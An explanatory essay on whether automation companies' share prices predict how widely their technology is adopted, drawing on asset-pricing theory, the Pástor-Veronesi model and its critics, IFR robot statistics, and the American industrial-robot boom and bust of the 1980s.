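# Do share prices of automation companies predict how widely their technology is adopted?

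## What a share price forecasts and how adoption is measured

Automation companies make machines and software that do work people would otherwise do, such as industrial robots, warehouse systems and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Many are publicly traded. A share gives its owner a claim on part of the company's future payouts, so its price depends on what traders expect those payouts to be. In that sense a share price is a forecast, and traders can lose money when it is wrong. But it forecasts one company's earnings, and the company's technology may spread much faster or slower than its earnings grow.

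Much of the current interest in such forecasts comes from AI. Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance and how much it will change the economy, and outsiders have no agreed way to tell which experts to believe. Share prices seem to offer an alternative. They pool many people's judgement, they change every trading day, and anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it. Investors have also bid up automation shares several times since the early 1980s, so there is a record to check the prices against.

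### From expected payouts to a price

The standard account of a share price is the present-value formula. The derivation in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, starts from the assumption that competition leaves no riskless profit untaken. With one constant discount rate, the formula is:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

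Here P is today's price, D₁ is the payout investors expect in a year, D₂ is the payout they expect the year after, and so on. The discount rate r is the yearly return they require, which is the interest rate on a safe asset plus a premium for risk. The premium is larger for shares that do badly when investors most need money. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today, because $100 invested at 10% would grow to $110.

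Suppose investors expect a young robot company to pay nothing for ten years and then a single $1,000 a share. If they require a return of 10% a year, the share is worth $386. If they come to expect $1,200 instead, the price rises to $463. If they still expect $1,000 but require only 8% a year, the price also rises to $463. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell whether investors have become more hopeful about robots or interest rates have fallen. This ambiguity matters most for companies whose profits are far off. If the $1,000 were due in one year, the same fall in the required return would raise the price by only 2%, from $909 to $926.

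For a mature company whose payouts grow at a steady rate g forever, the sum simplifies to the Gordon formula, P = D₁/(r − g), where D₁ is next year's payout and r is the discount rate. A payout of $5 next year, growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8% give a price of $100. Raising growth to 4% gives $125, and so does cutting the discount rate to 7%.

An investor can also start from a company's share price and work out the profits needed to justify it. Suppose the market values a company at $10 billion, 100 times its yearly earnings of $100 million, and investors require a return of 10% a year. If the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares, it must be worth about $26 billion in ten years for them to get that return. If its shares then trade at a more ordinary 20 times earnings, it must be earning $1.3 billion a year, thirteen times as much as today. If its earnings had only doubled,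 the company would be worth $4 billion at that multiple, and its shareholders would have lost 60% of their money.

### How far to trust the price

The case for treating share prices as forecasts rests on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably beat them. If investors could see that a share would rise a great deal next year, they would buy it now and push the price up until it was no longer a bargain. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three versions of the hypothesis, in which prices reflect past prices, all public information, or private information as well. Researchers have mostly tested the first two. The evidence is good over days and weeks. Event studies, which measure how prices move around dated pieces of news, usually find that the price jumps at once and then shows no further trend. One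 study of 88 American companies that announced their first dividend found a rise of about 5% around the announcement and no significant drift afterwards. Prices can still turn out wrong under the hypothesis, as long as nobody could have predicted the errors from what people knew at the time. A robot maker's shares can therefore trade at a high price in an efficient market even if the company later goes bankrupt.

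Share prices forecast less well over longer periods. Robert Shiller compared American share prices from 1871 to 1979 with the discounted value of the dividends that companies went on to pay. If prices were rational forecasts of that value, the value would equal the price plus an unpredictable error, so prices would vary less than the value. Shiller found that they varied far more. Critics objected that his statistics were valid only for series that fluctuate around a stable trend. In 1987, John Campbell and Shiller used tests that drop this requirement and again rejected the hypothesis that prices are rational forecasts of discounted dividends.

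Either discount rates move a great deal, or investors often expect payouts that never come. The prize committee thought it too early to say how much of the pattern reflected risk and how much mispricing, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary for the public, *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013). Cochrane (2011), in *Discount Rates*, had argued that all the variation in the ratio of prices to dividends corresponds to variation in discount rates. By contrast, De la O and Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, used surveys of people's forecasts and found that expected growth in payouts and earnings explained at least 93% of the movement in the price-dividend ratio and at least 63% of the movement in the price-earnings ratio for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

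These findings can be reconciled, because the surveyed expectations rose and fell with prices even when prices did not predict later growth. Researchers who infer expectations from later outcomes see high prices without extra growth and conclude that investors had accepted a lower return, while those who survey forecasters find that they expected growth and were mistaken. On either interpretation, high prices for the market as a whole have been a poor predictor of high profits. De la O and Myers also found that short-term expectations account for most of the variation, which makes it hard to use an index to forecast a technology's distant future.

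Share prices of single companies look more promising as forecasts. *What Drives Firm‐Level Stock Returns?* (Vuolteenaho, 2002) separated each company's returns into news about its future cash flows and news about the return investors require. For a typical share, cash-flow news had more than twice the variance of news about required returns, which was also highly correlated across companies. If robot makers' shares rise alone, the rise therefore probably reflects opinions about robot makers, whereas a rise shared with the whole market may only reflect a fall in the return investors require. Any comparison with adoption should start from how automation shares performed relative to other shares.

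### Makers, users and conglomerates

An automation share is normally a claim on a company that makes the technology, and makers are only one part of the chain. *World Robotics 2025*, the yearly statistical report of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), describes four kinds of company (Müller, 2025). Robot producers build the machines, distributors resell them with little or no change, system integrators combine them with conveyors, machine tools and other equipment into a working installation, and end users operate them. A carmaker that buys welding robots may keep the savings, or competition may force it to pass them on to car buyers. The robot producer's shareholders don't receive those savings in either case, which is one reason adoption and profit can diverge.

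Among makers, the share prices of pure plays are much easier to interpret than those of other companies. A pure play is a listed company that earns most of its revenue from the technology in question. Suppose investors decide that a robot business is worth twice what they had thought. If the business is a pure play, its share price doubles. If the robot business makes up 5% of the value of a conglomerate that also sells motors and transformers, the conglomerate's share price rises by 5%, and one bad quarter in another division can hide that rise. But many pure plays are young companies whose profits are expected far in the future, and the share prices of such companies respond most strongly to the discount rate.

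### Counting machines

Adoption is how widely a technology is used. The main source of data on industrial robots is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an association of robot suppliers, national robotics associations and research institutes. Its data cover nearly all suppliers worldwide and include two basic measures: installations, the number of robots put into service in a year, and operational stock, the number in service at the end of that year. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and the stock reached 5 million, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

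Both measures are approximate. The IFR accepts shipment figures from suppliers that cannot report installations, and Müller warns that a robot may cross a border without its producer's knowledge, or be in transit, in a warehouse or at an integrator's workshop at the end of the year. Such delays alone can create an apparent one-year lead or lag between share prices and installations.

The operational stock is mostly an estimate. Outside Japan, where the national association reports its own figure, the IFR adds up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that every robot leaves service after exactly twelve years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to fifteen. Companies in Germany and the United States can write robots off for tax over five or six years, which Müller considers too short, but he expects the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five.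 At a steady 600,000 installations a year, a twelve-year life gives a stock of 7.2 million, a fifteen-year life 9 million and a five-year life 3 million. Under the twelve-year assumption, the stock grows in any year when installations exceed those of twelve years earlier, even if they have just fallen sharply. A record stock is therefore weak evidence of a boom, and installations are the better series to compare with share prices.

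The IFR's definitions leave out some of what automation companies sell. An industrial robot must be reprogrammable, suited to more than one purpose and able to move along at least three axes. This excludes automated storage and retrieval systems, and the IFR counts the wheeled robots that carry goods around warehouses separately, as service robots. A warehouse-automation company could therefore prosper without adding to the industrial robot count. The IFR also keeps company-level data confidential, so outsiders can compare a robot maker's share price with national or world totals but not with the number of its own robots in these statistics. The data go back no further than 1993, too late for the American robot boom of the 1980s, and the North American figures before 2004 cover only members of the national trade association.

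Adoption can also be measured by money spent or by the share of firms using a technology, and these measures can move in different directions from the number of units installed. In January 2026 the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) put the market value of installations at an all-time high of $16.7 billion. The latest unit count at that time, for 2024, was 2% below its record of two years earlier, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). Spending can rise while units fall if buyers choose more expensive machines, and the reverse can happen when prices drop, which helps adoption but often hurts the makers. The share of firms also depends on how the machines are distributed. A thousand robots in one car plant and one robot in each of a thousand workshops are the same number of units, but in the workshops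 a thousand times as many firms have adopted. Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 employees, adjusts for the size of the workforce but not for this concentration. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) gives a world average of 152 in manufacturing and 1,066 for South Korea.

### A test for each boom

We can then test whether a rise in automation shares forecast anything by checking whether prices moved before adoption did, whether they improved predictions based on a simple trend or a published forecast, and whether adoption, profit, both or neither rose afterwards.

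Share prices that move a few months before adoption statistics are weak evidence that prices predict adoption. Makers report orders before their customers install the machines, so investors can be well ahead of the statistics by reading company accounts. The IFR released its count for 2025 in late September 2026, nine months after the year ended, and almost any price series will move before a number published that late.

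Comparing share prices with other forecasts is a harder test. Robot installations in 2024 were a little more than double those of ten years before, growth of just over 7% a year. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, again about 7% a year, so its forecast is close to an extension of the past trend. The forecast also draws on the opinions of leading robot manufacturers and major users. A boom in robot shares in 2026 would have contained extra information about adoption only if installations in 2029 were well above 800,000.

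What follows a boom falls into four outcomes:

| | Profits reach what the price required | Profits fall short |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption beats trend and forecast** | Adoption and profit | Adoption without profit |
| **Adoption does not beat them** | Profit without adoption | Neither |

Anticipation is a rise in valuation followed by more adoption than the trend or published forecasts had implied. It covers the whole upper row, including cases in which shareholders lost heavily. Hype is the "neither" outcome, a rise followed by neither such adoption nor profit. Profit without adoption is possible when, for instance, a maker with few rivals raises its prices or earns more from servicing machines already in place. Its investors were right about the company but not about the spread of the technology.

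One boom can rarely show whether share prices were good forecasts, because the payouts in the present-value formula are averages over possible futures. A 10% chance of $10,000 has the same expected value as a certain $1,000. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of success and investors priced them correctly, all ten would still fail about a third of the time. With thirty companies, the chance that all fail drops to about 4%. But companies in the same boom depend on the same technology and often on the same customers, so their failures are not independent, and even a long list of them is weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be.

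## Why adoption and share prices can go separate ways

Investors can correctly forecast how widely a technology will spread and still lose money on the companies behind it. Competition may pass the gains on to users, so adoption grows without raising profits. Investors may also demand a higher return once a technology matters to the whole economy, which lowers share prices even if expected profits are still rising.

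### Who keeps the gains

Suppose a robot maker finds a cheaper way to build its machines. At first it can keep part of the saving as extra profit. Then rivals copy the method or find their own, and each can win customers by charging a little less, until nearly all of the saving has gone to buyers.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society. In his model, an innovation lowers a company's costs, and the company cuts its price by somewhat less and keeps the difference as profit, which shrinks as competitors catch up. He applied the model to profits, prices and productivity in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. The 2.2% figure combines his estimate that innovators kept about 7% of the cost saving at first with his judgment that this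 profit eroded by about 20% a year.

If an innovation saves $100 a year forever, the savings are worth $1,111 today at a discount rate of 9%. If the innovator earns $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, those earnings are worth $24 today, or 2.2% of the value of the savings.

Nordhaus's figure is an average because he used economy-wide data rather than data on individual inventions. A maker with strong patents or few rivals may keep far more. Even 2% of the value of a very valuable technology can be a large sum, and shareholders lose only if they bought at a price based on the maker keeping a larger percentage.

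In a hypothetical example, a robot maker's unit sales rise tenfold over some years, while the price of a robot falls by 60% and the company's profit margin, the share of revenue left as profit, falls from 20% to 5%. Its revenue quadruples, but its profit stays the same.

| | Today | What a buyer of the shares expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
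| Price per robot | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Sales | $100 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Profit margin | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Profit | $20 million | $80 million | $20 million |

The buyer correctly predicted both adoption and the fall in robot prices, but assumed that the profit margin would hold. Profit is a quarter of what the buyer expected, so if the shares trade at the multiple of earnings the buyer assumed, the buyer loses three quarters of the investment. A buyer who had also failed to predict the fall in robot prices would have expected a profit of $200 million and lost 90%.

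The maker cut the cost of building a robot from $80,000 to $38,000, but the price fell by even more, from $100,000 to $40,000. It now sells ten times as many robots for the same total profit, and its customers get the gains. The original 1,000 buyers save $60,000 a robot, or $60 million a year. The 9,000 new buyers gain less per robot, because a robot was not worth $100,000 to them. If demand rises steadily as the price falls, they gain $30,000 each on average, or another $270 million a year.

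When makers of automation technology compete harder on price, the technology spreads faster but they earn less from it. Strong competition can therefore push adoption above forecasts and profits below them.

A share price boom can intensify this competition, because high valuations make it cheap for companies to raise money and expand. In *Real and Financial Industry Booms and Busts*, Hoberg and Phillips (2008) studied industry booms between 1972 and 2004. They found that in industries with many competitors, high valuations, heavy investment and new financing preceded sharply lower cash flows and poor share returns. A one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's relative valuation was associated with a 3% decline in operating cash flow, and a one-standard-deviation rise in new financing with a 5.5% decline. Analysts also overestimated earnings for the growth industries in this group. In industries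 dominated by a few companies, these relationships were weak and mostly not statistically significant.

One example is the Winchester disk drive, an early type of sealed hard disk. The market valued its makers at $5.4 billion in mid-1983 and at $1.4 billion by the end of the year, after their net income had fallen by 98%. Hard disks later became standard in personal computers.

Competition does not make share prices fall if investors already expect it. If the buyer in the example had expected a 5% margin, the shares would never have been expensive. Competition can explain why adoption brings little profit, but it explains a boom and crash only if investors underestimate it, as Hoberg and Phillips think they often do.

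### How good news can lower a share price

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which technology shares boom and crash even though every investor is rational. In the model, established companies (the "old economy") own nearly all the capital, and a tiny "new economy" of companies uses a new technology. Productivity, meaning yearly output per dollar of capital, averages about 12% with the old technology. Nobody knows how much the new technology would raise or lower that average. When it first appears, investors' best guess is no change, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

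In the model, converting the whole economy at once would be a bad gamble because gains and losses are equally likely, people dislike risk, and the switch is irreversible and uses up 10% of the capital converted. Trying the technology on a small scale costs nothing, so people begin there. They watch how productive the new companies are and revise their estimate of the gain. After eight years, they adopt the technology only if the estimated gain exceeds a threshold, which rises with the cost of conversion, people's dislike of risk and the remaining uncertainty. Under the paper's main assumptions, the threshold is about 3.9 percentage points, and only about 2% of new technologies reach it.

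Uncertainty raises the price of the new companies at first because growth compounds. A dollar that grows at 10% a year for 20 years becomes $6.73. If the rate is equally likely to be 6% or 14%, the dollar becomes either $3.21 or $13.74. The average of those is $8.47, which is 26% more than $6.73 even though the average growth rate is the same. When adoption has no chance of happening, the formula in Pástor and Veronesi's paper implies that the starting uncertainty raises the new companies' market value by about 73%. Their shares are therefore expensive even though the technology will probably never spread, because a high price in this model mostly reflects uncertainty about the technology.

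This premium lasts only while investors can diversify away the risk. As long as the new companies are a tiny part of the economy, someone who invests a small amount in each technology loses little if one fails. Once adoption looks likely, everyone's wealth depends on how productive the technology turns out to be, and no mix of shares removes that risk.

The effect on a price can be large. Ignoring interest, a share with equal odds of paying $200 or nothing is worth about $100 if the outcome has no bearing on the rest of people's wealth. If people instead have $120,000 when it pays and $80,000 when it doesn't, its price falls to about $33, although its expected payout is still $100. This calculation uses Pástor and Veronesi's assumption that the value of an extra dollar falls with the fourth power of wealth, so a dollar is worth about five times as much to people when the share pays nothing.

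Good news about the technology therefore pushes the share price up by raising expected profits, but also pushes it down by making adoption more likely, which raises the return investors require. The first effect is larger early on, when adoption is very unlikely, but the second is usually larger close to the adoption decision. Pástor and Veronesi compare two cases in which the estimated gain ends up just above or just below the threshold for adoption. Expected profits are almost identical in both, but under their main assumptions the new companies are worth about 80% less if adoption goes ahead.

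In Pástor and Veronesi's model, new companies gain nothing to offset the extra risk that wide adoption brings, because they already use the technology. Their example is Amazon, which used the internet early but did not own it. A robot maker, however, sells to the companies that adopt, so its sales rise with adoption. The model leaves out that income, so it probably overstates how far a robot maker's shares should fall.

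Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of a new technology. In those that ended in adoption, the new companies' market value relative to their capital rose and then fell, on average over five years. Their beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the rest of the market, rose from 0.75 to 1.5 in the second half of the period. Across all 50,000 histories, investors earned on average exactly the return they had expected. Only someone who picks out the successful technologies afterwards sees a regular rise and fall. Faster adoption and greater initial uncertainty made the pattern stronger.

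In another version, closer to Nordhaus's finding, all the productivity gains go to workers after some years. Prices followed a similar path, but rose and fell less under the same assumptions.

### Railroads and the internet

For the internet, Pástor and Veronesi used the technology-heavy NASDAQ index to represent the new economy and the combined index of the New York Stock Exchange and the American Stock Exchange to represent the old one. They measured beta and volatility from daily returns over the previous 500 trading days. NASDAQ's beta doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. Its volatility rose from 11% a year in 1995 to 47% at the start of 2002, while the combined index's volatility rose from 8% to 21%. The NASDAQ index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002.

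Internet use kept growing throughout the crash. The number of web servers rose from about 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001 and 65 million in mid-2005. The three-year average of productivity growth in American business rose from 1% in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005. These figures fit a model in which the internet's large-scale adoption became certain in 2002. But Pástor and Veronesi took that date largely from share prices, by looking for when beta peaked and prices stopped falling, so the timing is not independent evidence for the model.

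American railroads from 1830 to 1861 provide a test of the theory on a case that did not inspire it. Independent evidence dates their adoption to the late 1850s. The first railroad bridge over the Mississippi opened in 1856, and track mileage grew from 9,021 in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860. Railroad shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%. The beta of railroad shares, measured over 36 months, rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 and fell back to about 1.0 after 1857. Railroad shares sold for 24.9 times yearly dividends in 1846 and 6.5 times in 1857, while the ratio for other shares fell only from 14.0 to 9.1.

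Before 1848, no month has usable returns for more than five railroad shares, and the estimates of beta have wide margins of error. Share prices also reached their low point during the banking panic of October 1857, when investors had other reasons to sell. Pástor and Veronesi reply that interest rates rose and share prices fell months before the panic. The panic is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but a general credit squeeze would explain the same sequence even if railroads played no part.

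### Rational repricing or plain mistake

Pástor and Veronesi describe a boom and crash that people can recognise only afterwards, which looks much like a crash after a wave of excessive optimism. They use risk to tell the two apart. Beta rose sharply before adoption in both of the cases they studied, and theories of investor irrationality don't explain this because they usually have no role for economy-wide risk. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrationality may have played some part, and that their model cannot explain the overbuilding of the 1990s, when companies laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre that was still unused years later.

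The beta evidence gives some support to Pástor and Veronesi's model, but Hoberg and Phillips list several other reasons why shares may move together, including herding and swings in investor sentiment. Their own test was partly favourable to the model, since betas did rise after industry booms. The change in risk explained some of the poor returns that followed, but almost none in the industries with the highest valuations. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) also found that rising volatility and heavy share issuance during a steep run-up helped to predict low returns afterwards. Under Pástor and Veronesi's model, nothing investors can observe should predict a poor return, because they always expect a fair return for the risk.

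Statistical tests for bubbles can make the opposite error and wrongly flag a justified rise as a bubble. The standard test looks for prices that accelerate in a way that random fluctuation would not produce. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, ran it on simulated prices that were constructed to be correct. Their only unusual feature was a new technology that temporarily sped up dividend growth. The test is supposed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

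Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the NASDAQ's rise could be explained by productivity, patents and spending on information technology, and tested the rest for a bubble. The test no longer flagged May 1996, but it still flagged December 1999 to March 2000. A boom can itself increase patenting and investment, so the adjustment may remove some of the bubble along with the effect of the technology. This makes the remaining signal more credible. The result depends on a stable link between prices and those measures, and their own checks found that the link changed over time. Even so, it suggests that investors had good reason for much of the rise but pushed prices too high in the last few months.

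Gutierrez and Ready (2026) challenge the model most directly. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, they reran it with the original code. In the main version, people decide about adoption once, on a fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from "never" to "now", and the whole economy takes on the risk almost at once. This jump produces the 80% gap. If people can adopt whenever they like, good news only brings the expected date of adoption a little closer. Required returns then rise gradually, and the improvement in expected profits always outweighs that rise. With this change and the original paper's other main assumptions, they found that the new companies' shares rose steadily until adoption and never crashed.

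Pástor and Veronesi also tried free timing and reported that it made little difference, but they plotted the ratio of market value to capital rather than the share price. That ratio rises and falls because capital grows quickly and investors expect unusually high productivity to return to normal, while the share price keeps rising. Gutierrez and Ready could still produce a crash in some histories, but only with assumptions they consider implausible.

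They also checked whether share prices fell during the internet crash while expected profits were still rising, the one pattern that would set the model apart. Instead, the profitability of NASDAQ companies fell steeply along with prices. They compared trends and did not run a formal test, since nobody can observe the probability of adoption directly. I would still give this comparison more weight than the evidence from beta, because many things can raise a beta. Profits that fell while internet use grew also look much like the case of the robot maker whose margin shrank.

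### Prices before, during and after adoption

The explanations lead to different expectations for the shares of companies tied to a new technology.

| Explanation | Before adoption is likely | While it becomes likely and spreads | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition that investors foresee | Prices are modest | No crash, and profits stay thin | Ordinary returns while use grows |
| Competition that investors underrate | Prices rise on hopes of profit | Prices and profit forecasts fall together | Prices stay low while use grows |
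| Pástor and Veronesi, fixed decision date | Prices are high and volatile, and rise on good news | Prices fall although profit forecasts rise, and beta climbs | Fair returns for the risk, and beta falls back |
| The same model with free timing, as Gutierrez and Ready solve it | Prices rise on good news | Prices keep rising with profit forecasts | Fair returns for the risk |
| Excessive optimism | Prices rise faster than profits can justify | Prices fall when the mood changes, whatever happens to use | Use may grow or stall |

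A share price crash is therefore poor evidence that a technology has failed, because in two of these accounts it happens while the technology is succeeding. Profit forecasts made during the fall are more informative. If they were still rising, investors had probably become more wary of the risk. If they fell while installations grew, the makers were probably losing the gains to their customers. If both fell, investors had probably expected too much of the technology, at least for the time being.

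## The American robot boom of the early 1980s

Between 1981 and early 1983, at least three American makers of industrial robots sold shares to the public. Forecasters then expected robot sales to grow by about a third every year until 1990, but by 1991 most of the large American makers had left the business. Figures for the 1980s come from the American trade association, government agencies and Wall Street analysts, and often differ for the same year.

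### Forecasts for 1990

Unimation, the first company to make industrial robots, installed its first machine at a General Motors (GM) plant in New Jersey in 1961, about twenty years before the boom. *The Robot Revolution*, a Time magazine cover story (Friedrich, 1980), reported that Unimation had cost its parent company, Condec, at least $12 million before it first made a profit in 1975. It put the full cost of a typical robot in 1980 at $4.80 an hour, when a factory worker often cost $15 to $20. American makers expected to sell $90 million worth of robots that year. Wall Street analysts predicted growth of around 35% a year and sales of more than $2 billion by 1990. The industry's boosters talked of $4 billion, which would have required growth of 46% a year for ten years.

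One magazine printed an estimate that 800,000 Americans would be making robots by 1990, more than the whole motor industry employed. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, tried to replace such guesses with a forecast built up industry by industry. They estimated that American factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and would have between 50,000 and 100,000 by 1990. They also collected the forecasts that people in the industry took seriously.

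| Forecaster | Robots in use in the US by 1990 | Robots sold in the US in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Laura Conigliaro, Wall Street analyst | 122,000 | 31,350 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000 to 95,000 | 21,575 |
| Survey of experts, University of Michigan and Society of Manufacturing Engineers | 150,000 | 33,333 |
| Joseph Engelberger, president of Unimation | 150,000 | 40,000 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 | no figure |
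| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 | no figure |

These forecasts mostly extrapolated recent growth. *The Strategic Evolution of the Robotics Industry* (Schatz, 1983), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed estimates of about 200 robots in the United States in 1970 and 3,200 to 4,000 at the end of 1980. The number had therefore grown by roughly 30% a year, and Hunt and Hunt's range required annual growth of 28% to 39%. Much also depended on one customer, GM, which planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990 and to install nearly two thirds of them after 1985.

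### Fifty new makers

American robot makers' sales rose from $90 million in 1980 to about $185 million in 1982, by Schatz's figures. More than 50 firms entered the business within a few years, including General Electric, IBM, Westinghouse and Bendix. GM entered through a joint venture with the Japanese maker Fujitsu Fanuc. The four largest makers' share of sales fell from 88% in 1980 to 67% in 1982.

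In Esquire's *Industrial Robots* (1983), Conigliaro, who wrote a newsletter on the industry for the brokerage Prudential-Bache, compared the big companies' arrival to a seal of approval. Schatz was more sceptical. General Electric and Westinghouse had competed for decades, and he thought some companies entered robotics simply because a rival had and they feared missing out. He also wrote that a few start-ups had designed their products more for the stock market than for factories. If he was right, the fifty entrants were much weaker evidence of future demand than fifty independent judgements would have been.

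### What investors paid

Most robot makers were small divisions of large companies. Robots made up less than 1% of Westinghouse's sales and far less at IBM and General Electric. Investors who wanted to invest only in robots had few shares to choose from, and Schatz describes tremendous interest in those few.

Unimation was the largest. Its parent company, Condec, took it public in 1981, largely to raise cash for itself. Munson (2010), a former Unimation executive, recalls in the memoir *story of robotics innovation* that Unimation then owed Condec $19 million for the robot's development. The flotation paid off all of Unimation's debts and left $6 million for the business. Most of the investors' money therefore went to Condec, at a time when Unimation needed a new product. Neither Munson nor Schatz gives the offer price or Unimation's earnings, so the price-earnings multiple at flotation can't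 be calculated from their accounts.

Westinghouse bought Unimation in December 1982 for $107 million. Condec received $83 million and the public shareholders $24 million, at $21 a share. If Unimation had 32.1% of the American market in 1982, as Conigliaro estimated, its sales were about $59 million and Westinghouse paid 1.8 times sales. A lower government estimate of the whole market gives a multiple of 2.3.

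| Company | Transaction | Price | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimation | Flotation, 1981 | No figure in Munson or Schatz | Unknown |
| Unimation | Sale to Westinghouse, December 1982 | $107 million | About 2 times yearly sales |
| Prab Robots | Public from 1981 | No share price in Schatz | 36.5 times 1982 earnings |
| Automatix | Flotation, early 1983 | $19 a share | No earnings yet |

Prab, a small Michigan company that made simple robots for picking up and moving parts, was the only company in the group with a price-to-earnings ratio. If its shareholders wanted 10% a year, received no dividends and expected the shares to trade at 20 times earnings after ten years, its earnings had to grow 4.7-fold over the decade. Interest rates were high in the early 1980s, and a required return of 15% raises that figure to 7.4-fold. The $2 billion forecast implied that industry sales would grow almost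 elevenfold between 1982 and 1990. Prab's price was therefore modest for anyone who believed the forecast and assumed that Prab would keep its market share and profit margin.

Automatix required more faith from investors. It had yet to make a profit when it sold 1.15 million shares for about $22 million. If Conigliaro's market shares are right, its 1982 sales were about $8 million, so investors paid nearly three times its yearly sales for only part of the company.

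Each of these prices is from a single date. None of the accounts from the period tracks the share prices month by month or records what Prab's or Automatix's shareholders eventually got back. The accounts do show that the enthusiasm came late. Robot sales had been growing fast for a decade before these companies went public, and Friedrich's cover story appeared in December 1980.

### A prediction of ordinary profits

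In a thesis finished in May 1983, a few months after Automatix went public, Schatz argued that robot makers would earn only "normal" profits however fast sales grew. He reasoned that robot arms were a mature technology that competitors could copy, and that makers bought their motors and hydraulic parts from outside suppliers. A company without its own design could also license one from Japan or Europe. Automatix used arms from Hitachi, and General Electric, IBM and Westinghouse all sold licensed robots.

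Knowing how to build a robot was also less valuable than knowing how to use one, because each installation needed special grippers, fixtures and engineering. Companies that sold welding or paint-spraying equipment already had the customers and expertise to enter the market. The biggest buyers were a handful of carmakers that could push prices down and threaten to make robots themselves.

Schatz used Japan as his test case. Kawasaki, which had licensed Unimation's design in 1968, became the market leader there, but by 1981 more than 145 Japanese firms were making or developing robots and Kawasaki's share was about 6.5%. He expected the American leader to end up with 10% to 15% of its market at most.

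This is the argument that competition passes the gains to users, applied to the robot industry while investors were still buying. Schatz worked from trade magazines, analysts' newsletters and a few interviews, so investors could have reached the same conclusion without inside information. But price competition was already intense in 1982, so he was partly describing the present as well as predicting the future.

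He was right that profits would disappoint, but wrong about the structure of the industry. The Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (September 1991) reported that Fanuc's joint venture with GM had sales of $223 million in 1990, when American companies took $517 million in robot orders. If the two figures are comparable, the joint venture had more than 40% of the market. Profits were much worse than normal, and competition was only one of the reasons.

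### Losses began before the slump

Hogge and Cutchin (1983), in *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, surveyed 21 robot makers, which together accounted for more than 90% of American shipments, for the US International Trade Commission. The median maker's profit was 23% of sales in 1979. The median loss was 9% of sales in 1981 and 42% in 1982, and was expected to reach 49% in 1983. Part of this decline came from newcomers joining the sample with high development costs and few sales, but established makers lost money too.

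The makers had also built far too much capacity. Their plants could produce 1,264 robots a year in 1979 and 6,827 in 1983, and they never used more than 55% of that capacity. Hogge and Cutchin wrote that the makers had expanded for a surge in demand that "never materialized". A recession in 1982 had hit the car industry, the robot makers' main customer. Even so, the makers forecast that production would grow about 60% a year, from 3,400 robots in 1984 to 22,000 in 1988. The forecast included cheap educational robots, but it shows that two years of losses had done little to change their expectations.

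Robot shipments rose from 3,060 units worth $194 million in 1983 to 6,209 worth $443 million in 1985, according to trade association data in *Robots* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago newsletter. Analysts had predicted in 1982 that sales would reach $500 million by 1985, and shipments fell only about a tenth short. They also expected sales to exceed $1 billion before 1990.

Growth stopped in 1986. The Chicago Fed's figures show shipments level at $441 million. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported in 1987 that sales had fallen by a quarter, from $483.2 million to $363.8 million, and from 6,748 robots to 5,713. Both sets of figures come from the trade association, and they may differ because one counts shipments and the other orders. GM, which had accounted for 40% of the market, was rethinking its automation plans. The association feared that sales would fall by another 30%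 in 1987, and most of the leading makers stayed away from that year's trade show in Chicago. In July 1987, Time, which had put the robot revolution on its cover in 1980, looked back on the $4 billion forecast as a hope that had not been met.

The forecasts of robot sales were nearly right after three years but wrong by half after eight. Investors who watched sales in 1984 and 1985 would have seen the forecasts coming true. This kind of error does the most damage to the share prices of young companies, because their value depends mainly on later profits.

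### Who supplied the robots

The US Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, published in 1991, covers the years after the peak. The industry as a whole lost money in every year from 1985 to 1989 except 1986, when it had a return of 2.3%. American makers' shipments fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to less than $150.6 million in 1989, while imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million.

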